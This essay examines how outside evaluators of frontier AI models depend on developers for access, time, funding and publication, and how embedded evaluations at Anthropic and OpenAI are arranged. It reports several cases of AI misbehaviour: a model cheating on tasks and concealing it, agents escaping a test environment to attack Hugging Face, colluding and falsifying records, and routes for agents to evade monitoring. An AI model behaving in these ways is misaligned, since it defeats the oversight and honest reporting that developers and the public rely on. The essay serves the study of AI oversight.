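The Gujarat trial lasted two years, and the engineering colleges that did the re-checks might have begun colluding with auditors if it had continued. Its auditors also measured pollution, which a second team can measure again with the same instruments. Re-checking a financial audit would be harder, because the second auditor would first have to learn the company's books. For the same reason, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning financial auditors for more than a year at a time.

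Gujarat could still separate the effects of its own reforms. Its software already assigns auditors at random, so the pollution board could introduce re-checks at half the plants and compare the auditors' readings with an independent team's readings in both groups.

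## How outside evaluators of AI came to depend on developers

An evaluator can't test an AI model before its release unless the developer grants access, whereas the engineering colleges in Gujarat could check an auditor's readings by measuring the same chimney again.

In the summer of 2022 Beth Barnes left OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, after three years as a researcher there. She thought a neutral outside organisation should develop tests for dangerous abilities, and founded the non-profit that became METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). TIME reported that by March 2024 it had 20 employees and had worked with both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic. METR first tested whether a model could earn money, acquire computing power and spread copies of itself across the internet. The models of the time did badly, even when researchers gave them extra tools and training. METR's policy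 director still warned that the tests themselves were "not ready". *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes METR's early work with developers as pilots with no formal arrangements or commitments on access.

### Who tests models, and at whose invitation

By the summer of 2026 several organisations were doing this work. METR mainly measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete on its own. Apollo Research, based in Britain, looks for deception, and the non-profit SecureBio tests whether a model has enough biological knowledge to help someone make a weapon. Commercial firms take part too. Scale AI, for example, agreed to test models for the US government's institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Britain has its own AI Security Institute.

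The developer gives these evaluators one or more versions of a model, usually a few weeks or days before release. The evaluators give the model questions or tasks, analyse the results and report back. The developer may then add safeguards, delay the release or go ahead with it. It often summarises the findings in a system card, the report it publishes with a new model.

Almost all outside evaluation is voluntary for developers. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the European Union's AI Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but does not require it. In September 2026, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a promise at the White House to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, but the government announced no regulation to back it. The developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum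 (2025), recommends outside assessment "where appropriate". In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, Elon Musk's company xAI answered that it had commissioned no outside tests of dangerous abilities before releasing the model it was asked about.

### Access

OpenAI normally gives evaluators the version of a model that it intends to release. It provides deeper access when it considers this necessary, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). This can include a "helpful-only" model, which answers even harmful requests, or the model's written reasoning. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the deepest access it had granted for o3 was to a helpful-only or base version without filters. It did not let evaluators retrain the model or inspect its internal workings directly.

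An evaluator's level of access affects what its tests can prove. If a model refuses to help design a virus, the evaluator needs to know whether the model could have helped. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI had switched off the biological content filters, but the model itself still refused many tasks in a test of protein design. SecureBio could draw few conclusions from the remaining answers.

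Sometimes an evaluator also has to rely on the developer's own results. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in hours of human work, that a model can complete half the time. The model cheated so often that the answer depended on how METR counted the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours |
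| Discard the attempt | 71 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours |

METR considered none of these figures reliable. It concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of its rivals, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. Its use of OpenAI's scores is an example of the dependence on a firm's information described by Laffont and Tirole and by McCarty, although METR disclosed it to readers.

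OpenAI also advises evaluators on method. A model's score depends partly on its harness, the software that lets it use tools and keep track of a long task. In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), OpenAI asks evaluators to run at least a baseline test of its models with Codex, its own coding tool. It hopes the playbook will influence national and international standards. This advice gives OpenAI influence over the test but doesn't obviously make it easier to pass, because a better harness usually reveals more ability, which makes a model look more dangerous. The advice could be more of a problem when evaluators compare different companies' models. OpenAI suggests Codex as one possible common harness for these comparisons, and Codex may work best with OpenAI's own models.

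### Time

Before OpenAI released its Astra model, SecureBio agreed to test it in five business days and reduced the scope of its assessment. It then received only four days, according to a SecureBio disclosure reported by NPR. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that evaluators wrote for themselves, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

Suppose a model has a serious fault that evaluators have a 10 per cent chance of finding on any given day. They would find it within four days 34 per cent of the time and within 20 days 88 per cent of the time. A clean result after four days is therefore much weaker evidence that the model is safe than one after 20 days. If the evaluators do find the fault, the short deadline does not weaken that evidence.

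Other evaluators have had experiences similar to SecureBio's. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release, and he expected the problem to get worse. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a non-profit, said the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms.

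Developers may rush testing because they are racing one another, not because they want to weaken it. Apollo Research's head, Marius Hobbhahn, said in Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* that without hard constraints a company can easily persuade itself to cut testing short. If a developer sets a deadline because a rival is about to release a model, this is not deliberate enough to count as capture, but it can still leave the public with a poor test.

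### Money and free computing

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in cash or in free use of its models, though some decline. It promises that payment never depends on the results. That promise removes the most direct incentive to report favorable results, but evaluators still have a reason to please OpenAI if they want to be hired for the next model. SecureBio asks developers to cover its costs in some projects and takes no money in others, and it discloses in its public reports which arrangement applied.

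METR does not accept payment from AI companies. Its 2024 tax filing, available in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, shows revenue of $13.6 million. Contributions made up 99.7 per cent of this, and none came from selling services. METR spent $8.2 million that year and ended it with net assets of $5.4 million, enough for about eight months at that rate. In October 2024, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million more through a group of philanthropists, roughly two years' spending. METR also lists foundations, individual donors and the British institute among its supporters, and has a small contract with the European AI Office.

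Developers give METR "significant free tokens". Tokens are the small pieces of text that AI models process, and companies usually charge by the token. METR uses the free ones for general research and engineering as well as for evaluations. In a disclosure quoted by NPR, METR acknowledged that this free use and its work on unreleased models give it an incentive to keep "a cordial relationship" with the companies. Barnes had earlier written that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

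METR could refuse the tokens too, but its tests might become less accurate if donors did not replace them. OpenAI notes in its playbook that when the British institute raised a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens in simulated cyberattacks, performance improved by up to 59 per cent and was still rising. An evaluator with too few tokens would therefore underestimate what a model can do. Even a rich evaluator would need the developer's consent to get access to an unreleased model.

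Funding can also come with an obligation not to disclose it. In November 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models, without disclosing that OpenAI had paid for it. Epoch AI revealed this on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about a quarter of the problems, far more than any earlier model. Some mathematicians who had written problems had not known of OpenAI's role. In January 2025 Epoch AI said that its agreement with OpenAI had prevented it from disclosing the partnership sooner, and that it should have negotiated harder to be open with the mathematicians.

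OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had promised orally not to train on them, and that Epoch AI was holding some problems back as a check. Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke the promise. The case is good evidence that a developer's terms can hide a conflict of interest, but it is not evidence that the money changed a score. Epoch AI's *Our funding* now discloses the partnership and lists Google among the companies with which Epoch AI has financial or contractual ties.

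### Control over publication

OpenAI's assessors sign non-disclosure agreements. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 require assessors to get written approval before publishing. Confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models, any work the assessor has produced with them and the terms of the contract. The excerpts treat a version of a model as unreleased if the public does not have it on the planned publication date. Evaluators often test early versions that never become public, so OpenAI could still control some results after it launches the finished model.

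OpenAI describes its review as a check for confidentiality and factual accuracy. METR agrees that developers may reasonably protect their secrets, but its report on GPT-5.6 Sol shows that OpenAI's rights went further. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR had an informal understanding that they would look only for confidential material, and it writes that their review did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to regard the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

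SecureBio's stricter rule lets developers identify confidential business information before publication but does not let them remove unfavourable findings. This is hard to reconcile with a contract that requires written approval for every publication. OpenAI calls its contract excerpts illustrative, so SecureBio may have negotiated better terms, or it may be relying on OpenAI not to use all its rights.

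Developers have even more control over their own system cards. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it either agrees on excerpts with evaluators or writes its own summary and shows it to them beforehand, and that it has the final say over what a card contains. An evaluator can publish a separate report, as SecureBio did for GPT-5.5, but many readers will see only the card. They may not know who tested a model. For example, METR's confidentiality policy covers its relationships with developers, according to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026).

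### Former employees and shared outlook

Barnes and Miles Brundage both came from OpenAI, Barnes to METR and Brundage to the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes outside audits. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that Brundage led policy research at OpenAI for seven years and left in October 2024. AVERI has raised $7.5 million, including donations from employees of leading AI companies. METR now refuses donations from such employees, although Barnes was earlier open to them within limits.

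A former employee may share a developer's assumptions, just as the former auditors who reviewed accounts for the SEC seem to have shared those of their old firms. But people also leave because they disagree. Barnes told TIME that she had been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees and that she expected to be more effective outside. Brundage says that AI companies "kind of write their own rules" and wants to end this. Their careers show that they know the industry well, but don't show that they sympathize with it.

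The prospect of a future job at a developer is a separate concern. METR competes with developers for the same researchers, and Barnes writes that the companies' rising pay makes recruiting harder. The hope of such a job could make an evaluator more lenient, more diligent or both, as with the credit analysts Kempf studied, but nobody has done a similar study of AI evaluators.

Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics also object to some evaluators' close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has long been concerned about disasters caused by AI. If those ties affect evaluators' judgement, they probably make evaluators too alarmed, whereas dependence on developers would probably make them not alarmed enough. The same organisation could be subject to both influences, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel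 out.

### Whether government institutes are less dependent

Government institutes don't need developers' money, and a developer that shuts one out risks provoking a law. But the institutes still rely on developers for access. When the British institute tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026, its experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting past a model's safeguards on many different requests. OpenAI said that it had fixed the weakness, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not properly test the final configuration. The public therefore had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked. OpenAI also had no duty to wait for the institute's approval.

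The institute made the jailbreak public even though it relied on a developer for access. But a government may not learn about every bad result. Under the arrangement in Scale AI's *First independent model evaluator for the USAISI*, a developer could have its model tested and then choose whether to share the results with the US institute.

Governments also recruit from the industry. The US Commerce Department reportedly lined up Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to direct its institute in 2026, then changed its mind while he was going through the formalities of joining. According to Transformer, the job was reportedly going to Chris Fall, who had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science. If a minister can replace an institute's director at short notice, the institute may have to please the government even if it doesn't have to please developers, and the government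 may want its own country's companies to do well.

Public money can also make private evaluators less dependent on developers. SecureBio belongs to a group of organisations that won a three-year contract to help the European Commission monitor whether AI makes biological, chemical and nuclear weapons easier to obtain. The Commission pays for this work, so SecureBio does not have to please a developer to earn the fee. But public funding does not by itself give evaluators earlier access to models.

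### The evaluators' own remedies

Evaluators have tried to limit their dependence through AEF-1, which sets out minimum conditions for an assessment. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, published it, and several organisations have adopted it. As SecureBio applies the standard, an evaluator has to:

- seek enough access and time, and state in its report if it did not get them;
- disclose funding and other conflicts of interest, and never accept payment that depends on the results;
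- choose its own methods and control its own analysis and writing;
- state whether any redactions materially affect the conclusions.

These rules can expose pressure on evaluators. In the Astra case, SecureBio reported how little time it had, and AEF-1 let it tell the public that four days fell short of the standard's 20. But AEF-1 binds only evaluators, so it gave SecureBio no way to obtain the rest of that time.

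In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) made a more ambitious proposal, to grade every audit on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels by how far its conclusions depend on trusting the developer. Level 1 corresponds to the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and are mostly limited to judging a particular system. At level 2, auditors would see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine risks across the whole organisation, including from models used only internally. At level 4, they could rule out any significant deception by the company. The paper's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and AVERI, which would be among the organisations doing or promoting the audits.

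Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all developers of the most capable models and level 2 soon for the leading ones. They consider levels 3 and 4 currently impossible for technical and organisational reasons. The levels would help readers distinguish the assurance offered by a short test of one model from that offered by a long investigation of a company, but would not make a developer agree to the longer investigation.

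Brundage and colleagues also propose several rules to protect auditors' independence: mandatory disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies in either direction. They want urgent work on ways to pay auditors that depend less on the companies, and a separate body to oversee the auditors. Many of these ideas come from finance, where few of them have been tested in controlled studies.

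### Pressure and bias

Contracts, disclosures and the developers' own answers provide strong evidence that developers can put pressure on evaluators, but there is no comparable evidence that pressure has changed a published finding. Evaluators have published findings that were unflattering to developers. METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any public model it had tested in the same way, and that the model sometimes concealed misbehaviour. SecureBio reported that GPT-5.5 outscored every human expert on a test of practical virology, and that its refusals sometimes contained part of the answer it was refusing to give.

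If a developer had blocked a worse report than these, though, outsiders would probably not know. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely reveals whether anyone softened or withheld a negative finding. Readers can learn from the published reports that developers do not suppress everything, but not how often they suppress something.

Bias would also be hard to recognise in how an evaluator interprets the facts. METR called the discovery of Sol's misbehaviour reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious faults. A critic could call that generous to OpenAI, but METR gave its reasons and added that it might worry more if future models showed fewer faults, because they could have learned to hide them. An evaluator with no ties to OpenAI could have reached the same view.

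Researchers could check pre-release evaluations for bias by repeating the tests after release, when evaluators can use the public version of a model without the developer's permission. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that evaluators may publish such results without its approval. If evaluators with no developer ties regularly found more dangers than the earlier reports described, that would suggest the earlier reports were too lenient. The comparison would be less exact than the re-checks in Gujarat, because the public version has its safeguards switched on and may hide the reasoning that the first evaluators could read.

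## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Tests repeated after a model's release cannot show how its developer used it before then. AI companies use their most capable models internally to write code, run experiments and monitor other models. Whether this is dangerous depends on what the models are allowed to do, how closely the company watches them and whether anyone acts on a warning. An evaluator who can only send questions to a finished model learns little about these conditions.

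In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, could attack software. Hundreds of the agents escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, many safety researchers, including Apollo's, think outsiders working permanently inside OpenAI could have prevented this. Nobody can know whether they would have noticed in time, but the harm happened during internal testing, which outside evaluators did not normally see.

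### What inside access can reveal

In an embedded assessment, outside staff work inside a developer with access to its systems, employees and documents. Charnock and colleagues argue that this can expose faults that are no longer visible in the finished model. For example, a model may openly reason about deceiving people midway through training, then learn to keep such reasoning out of its written thoughts. While OpenAI was training o3, the rate at which the model mentioned that it might be being tested rose from 2 per cent to more than 20 per cent. An evaluator who saw only the final version could not have tracked that rise or investigated its cause.

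Employees also know things that nobody has written down, and an evaluator can compare what they say with the official documents. Developers gain some security because outsiders can use company laptops in a supervised office instead of connecting over the internet. Evaluators can also be attacked. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

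The disadvantage is that an evaluator working inside a developer depends on that developer even more than an outside evaluator does. The inside evaluator needs the developer's consent to stay, and its staff work beside the people they are judging. Charnock and colleagues accept that evaluators may soften their findings if they rely on a developer for future work or become close to its employees.

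Suppose an outside evaluator has a 20 per cent chance of finding a serious fault and would always publish it. An evaluator inside the company has a 60 per cent chance of finding it but, to stay on good terms, would publish only half of what it finds. The public would then have a 30 per cent chance of learning about the fault, up from 20 per cent with the outside evaluator, and the developer could fix the faults that stayed private. Inside access would leave the public less informed only if the evaluator held back more than two-thirds of its findings. But people may trust a clean report from an insider more, so each omission could do more harm. Nobody has measured how often embedded evaluators hold findings back.

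### The first visits

METR carried out the first embedded assessment in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic testing part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. The tester found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic fixed one of them within 24 hours. METR described one fault as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's internal systems. The assessment is good evidence that inside access can uncover problems that remote testing would miss.

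METR used the results in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Google, Meta and OpenAI also supplied non-public information. None of the companies had a right to approve the report. Even so, METR wrote that its need for good working relationships had influenced the design of the exercise, including its offer of a "silent exit" to companies, and had led it to set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. Some details that supported the report's main claims were removed without a note to readers.

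At OpenAI, METR worked with Redwood Research, another safety non-profit. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from each tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. The researchers saw internal code and documents, spoke to some technical staff, and worked under escort on OpenAI-issued devices. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found several ways in which agents could have escaped monitoring or exceeded their permissions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness affecting its working safeguards, but they had not verified this.

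A separate team of two METR employees and one from Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI first gave them two days on its premises. It invited them back twice after they questioned how it had compiled the data and pointed out that the data were incomplete, which brought the total to six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Agents also falsified small parts of roughly 7 per cent of the records the team checked.

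METR took no fee for the investigation but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI decided which dates and questions the team could examine, and excluded its own response to the incident from the investigation. The team could not query the main model involved. It had so much material to read that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details (Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026).

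OpenAI also had wide control over the published report. METR could describe the general scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed the public version to quote only 30. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report noted. But METR also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

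In a footnote, METR admitted that it had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. It wrote that this concern "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stood by its claims and conclusions. The footnote is more direct evidence that dependence can influence what an evaluator publishes than anything from the earlier pre-release tests. It does not show that METR hid a serious finding, and the published account was not flattering to OpenAI. Because an evaluator can go easier on one company simply to get access to others, the footnote also does not show that OpenAI asked for leniency, which Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture would require.

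### The September pledges and the White House accord

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that his company was "unilaterally committing" to host a team of outside evaluators. He promised them ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic could redact some kinds of sensitive information from their reports but not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

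OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September, promising independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for the idea. The six companies that signed the White House promise that month were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI calls the agreement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and describes it as a commitment to independent assessments of its safety controls. A developer could arrange such assessments without giving anyone the access that Amodei and Altman offered.

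Negotiations over the details were difficult. In October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared that evaluators might leak trade secrets or take what they learned to a rival. These concerns are reasonable, since the evidence that a model is dangerous may include details of how the company built it. But a developer could also cite them to remove evidence that embarrasses it, and outsiders who cannot see the evidence have no way to tell whether it was removed to protect trade secrets or to avoid embarrassment.

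On 14 October METR published its own conditions. It asked for private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that the company had recently become more open.

### METR's team at Anthropic

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks.

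Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents or practices. It can require redactions within narrow categories, but METR can publicly dispute them without revealing the missing information. Because METR has read the original, the prospect of a public complaint can discourage Anthropic from removing too much. This works only if METR is willing to complain, and METR had set itself a high bar for contesting redactions in its earlier report.

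Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator may publicly dispute |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 |

METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. SecureBio, in the first tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio wider access and publication rights after the review. Anthropic makes that decision, and it could reward an evaluator for careful work or for being agreeable. An evaluator in the first tier therefore has reason to please the company, both to get its current report published and to get better terms for the next one.

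Anthropic also announced in September that it was preparing to work with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture. Faculty would evaluate models, try to make them misbehave and check whether they act as intended. Accenture also sells Anthropic's products, so it could lose business if Faculty wrote a damaging report. Arthur Andersen had a comparable conflict at Enron, though Accenture's interest is less direct because its income from Anthropic's products depends on what customers think of them as well as on Anthropic's goodwill. A published report could affect both. Anthropic says its partnerships other than the one with METR are at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights, which for now reduces the damage a biased assessment could do.

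In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that METR's team of six is too small to audit a leading AI developer. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and points out that the resident examiners at large banks, to whom Anthropic compared the team, work in bigger groups and rotate. John Strand, who owns another security firm, welcomes the arrangement and hopes other developers will copy it. Both can be right, since six people may find serious faults but still be unable to vouch for what they didn't have time to check. The Hugging Face investigation had already shown that the volume of material can quickly overwhelm a small team.

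### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce and Goodfire are research laboratories that study the behavior and internal workings of AI models. California sued OpenAI the same week. The state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control.

Apollo will place six people inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will check:

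- Training did not reward such behaviour.
- Demanding tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo can study relevant code, training data and unfinished versions of models, but only for the models, periods and questions that it and OpenAI have agreed on. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that OpenAI may withhold information if it is technically hard to provide, would create a security risk or would reveal intellectual property. OpenAI has promised not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable.

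OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest others. Apollo can publish what an employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that managers ignored a warning. If no document records the warning and OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo cannot report the allegation. It can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

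Apollo plans two public reports, which will include the questions it could not assess. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence, but Apollo is allowed to explain how the removal affects its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. The right to disclose such gaps can help evaluators get more evidence, because a company may prefer to provide what is missing rather than let readers learn about the gap. During the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI supplied fuller records after METR and Redwood had noted in a draft that the first set was incomplete.

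METR has more freedom over its methods. It will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. METR will set its own priorities and design its own experiments within the access it has agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October. The two have also preliminarily agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that they were still discussing its scope.

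Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's safety tests are good enough. In 2027 it also plans to study how the company uses the results to decide whether a model is ready for release. The second study could be especially informative, because a developer can run excellent tests and then ignore them. But Transluce will have access only to the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved beforehand.

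Goodfire's task is closer to technical help than to oversight. Its researchers will examine the inner workings of models during training, help correct unwanted behaviour and report mainly to OpenAI's staff, although they will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but the possibility of a future sale still gives it an unusually large financial reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

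The table compares three of the arrangements.

| | METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face attack | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | No fee, but about $400,000 of free model use | METR's policy is to refuse fees from AI companies | OpenAI offers all its assessors cash or free model use |
| Contact with employees | OpenAI staff answered questions and collected data | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | OpenAI selects interviewees, and Apollo can suggest others |
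| Limits on access | OpenAI set the dates and questions, and the team could not query the main model | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Only agreed models, periods and questions, with further exceptions for security, intellectual property and technical difficulty |
| Control of publication | OpenAI could remove any non-public information beyond the general terms | Anthropic has no veto, and METR can dispute its narrow redactions | Apollo publishes its own conclusions, but OpenAI can restrict the evidence |
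| Length | Six days over three visits | Amodei promised ongoing access | Four months |

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Critics objected that the November agreements fell well short of what Altman had offered. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff might discuss a problem long before it reached a formal document. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

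Tomek Korbak used to work at OpenAI and was the technical contact for the outside team that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He objected that the programme treats auditors like contractors hired for particular tasks, according to Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, reports that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of an assessor's team. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. He took this as a sign that the company was retreating from the pledge.

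OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list and can request an official statement about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, wrote that the company was opening some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. Apollo called its pilot an ambitious first step towards broader access, but says a fully independent assessment would require the same access an employee has, including to records that a developer might prefer to hide.

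The critics are right that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. An employee does not need permission to talk to most colleagues, and even Apollo wants more than it has received. It is less clear that the agreements will produce poor assessments. METR can choose what to look for in OpenAI's largest training run, and evidence from the records does not depend on which employees OpenAI selects for interviews. The restrictions on interviews are more serious for questions about conduct, such as whether managers pressed staff to ignore a warning, because the records may contain nothing about it. An employee who wants to report such conduct must also use a process that the employer can observe.

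OpenAI has legal reasons for caution too. Charnock and colleagues note that a court can order a company to hand over what an outside assessor has written, as happened to the bank Capital One after a data breach. As long as embedded assessments are voluntary, a developer that allows them may create evidence against itself, a risk competitors can avoid by refusing them. California's lawsuit makes this a practical concern for OpenAI. This risk could explain some of the restrictions even if OpenAI has nothing to hide, but the public loses the same information either way.

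Both companies also choose their own evaluators, as the factories in Gujarat did before the trial there, and this worried experts who spoke to Reuters. Anthropic and OpenAI have not obviously looked for lenient evaluators. Both chose METR, which had already publicly reported serious weaknesses at each company, and Mowshowitz considers all four of OpenAI's choices credible. But a developer could replace a strict evaluator when an agreement ends without having to tell the public why.

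### Terms that would protect independence

Charnock and colleagues proposed a fuller set of terms in September 2026. They want assessments to run continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents. Evaluators would have the same access as the developer's own risk assessors or senior safety researchers. If they asked for more information, the developer would have to provide it or give a specific reason for refusing. At OpenAI, by contrast, an assessor starts with an agreed list and has to ask for anything else.

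Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every three months, with full editorial control, and state whether any redactions affected their conclusions. The developer would publish a response and a timetable for any changes. A named senior employee would be responsible for acting on the findings, and evaluators could take serious or unresolved problems to the board. Eventually, Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to be able to take problems to the government too. They found no formal procedure of this kind in METR's public account of its first visit to Anthropic, where fixing the problems METR found depended on the company's willingness.

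The proposal would also require evaluators to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. The AI Evaluator Forum, which published AEF-1, has set similar minimum conditions for embedded work. These include AEF-1's rules on editorial control and payment, and they also rule out significant commercial ties to the developer. Faculty seems unlikely to meet the condition on commercial ties while Accenture sells Anthropic's products, unless the sales are too small to count as significant.

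Charnock and colleagues suggest two protections beyond their minimum recommendations. Evaluators could rotate between assessments and observe a cooling-off period before joining the developer they had assessed or one of its rivals. Few people are qualified to do the work, so rotation may not always be possible. In that case, colleagues who work elsewhere could review the embedded team's findings. Such a review seems the most practical of the three protections for a team of six, and it resembles the separate review at Moody's.

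Evaluators would also need legal protection. The developer could agree by contract not to sue them for honest testing within the agreed scope, and to preserve their right to report serious wrongdoing to the authorities. Without these terms, an evaluator might avoid a promising line of investigation for fear of a lawsuit.

None of this would bind a developer that had not agreed to it. Charnock and colleagues discuss an exit clause that would let a company block publication of the findings as long as the public learned that an assessment had taken place. The clause might lead more companies to take part, but it would be most useful to those with the worst results. Their final recommendations do not include it.

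### Results so far

The visits between March and August 2026 produced findings that led both companies to fix faults. The longer arrangements have produced much less public evidence. On 20 October and 5 November, after its team had started working inside Anthropic, METR published reviews of two chapters of the company's August risk report, but its list of publications does not attribute either review to that team. METR had already reviewed Anthropic's risk reports from outside several times. Apollo's two reports and the results of OpenAI's other November agreements are still to come.

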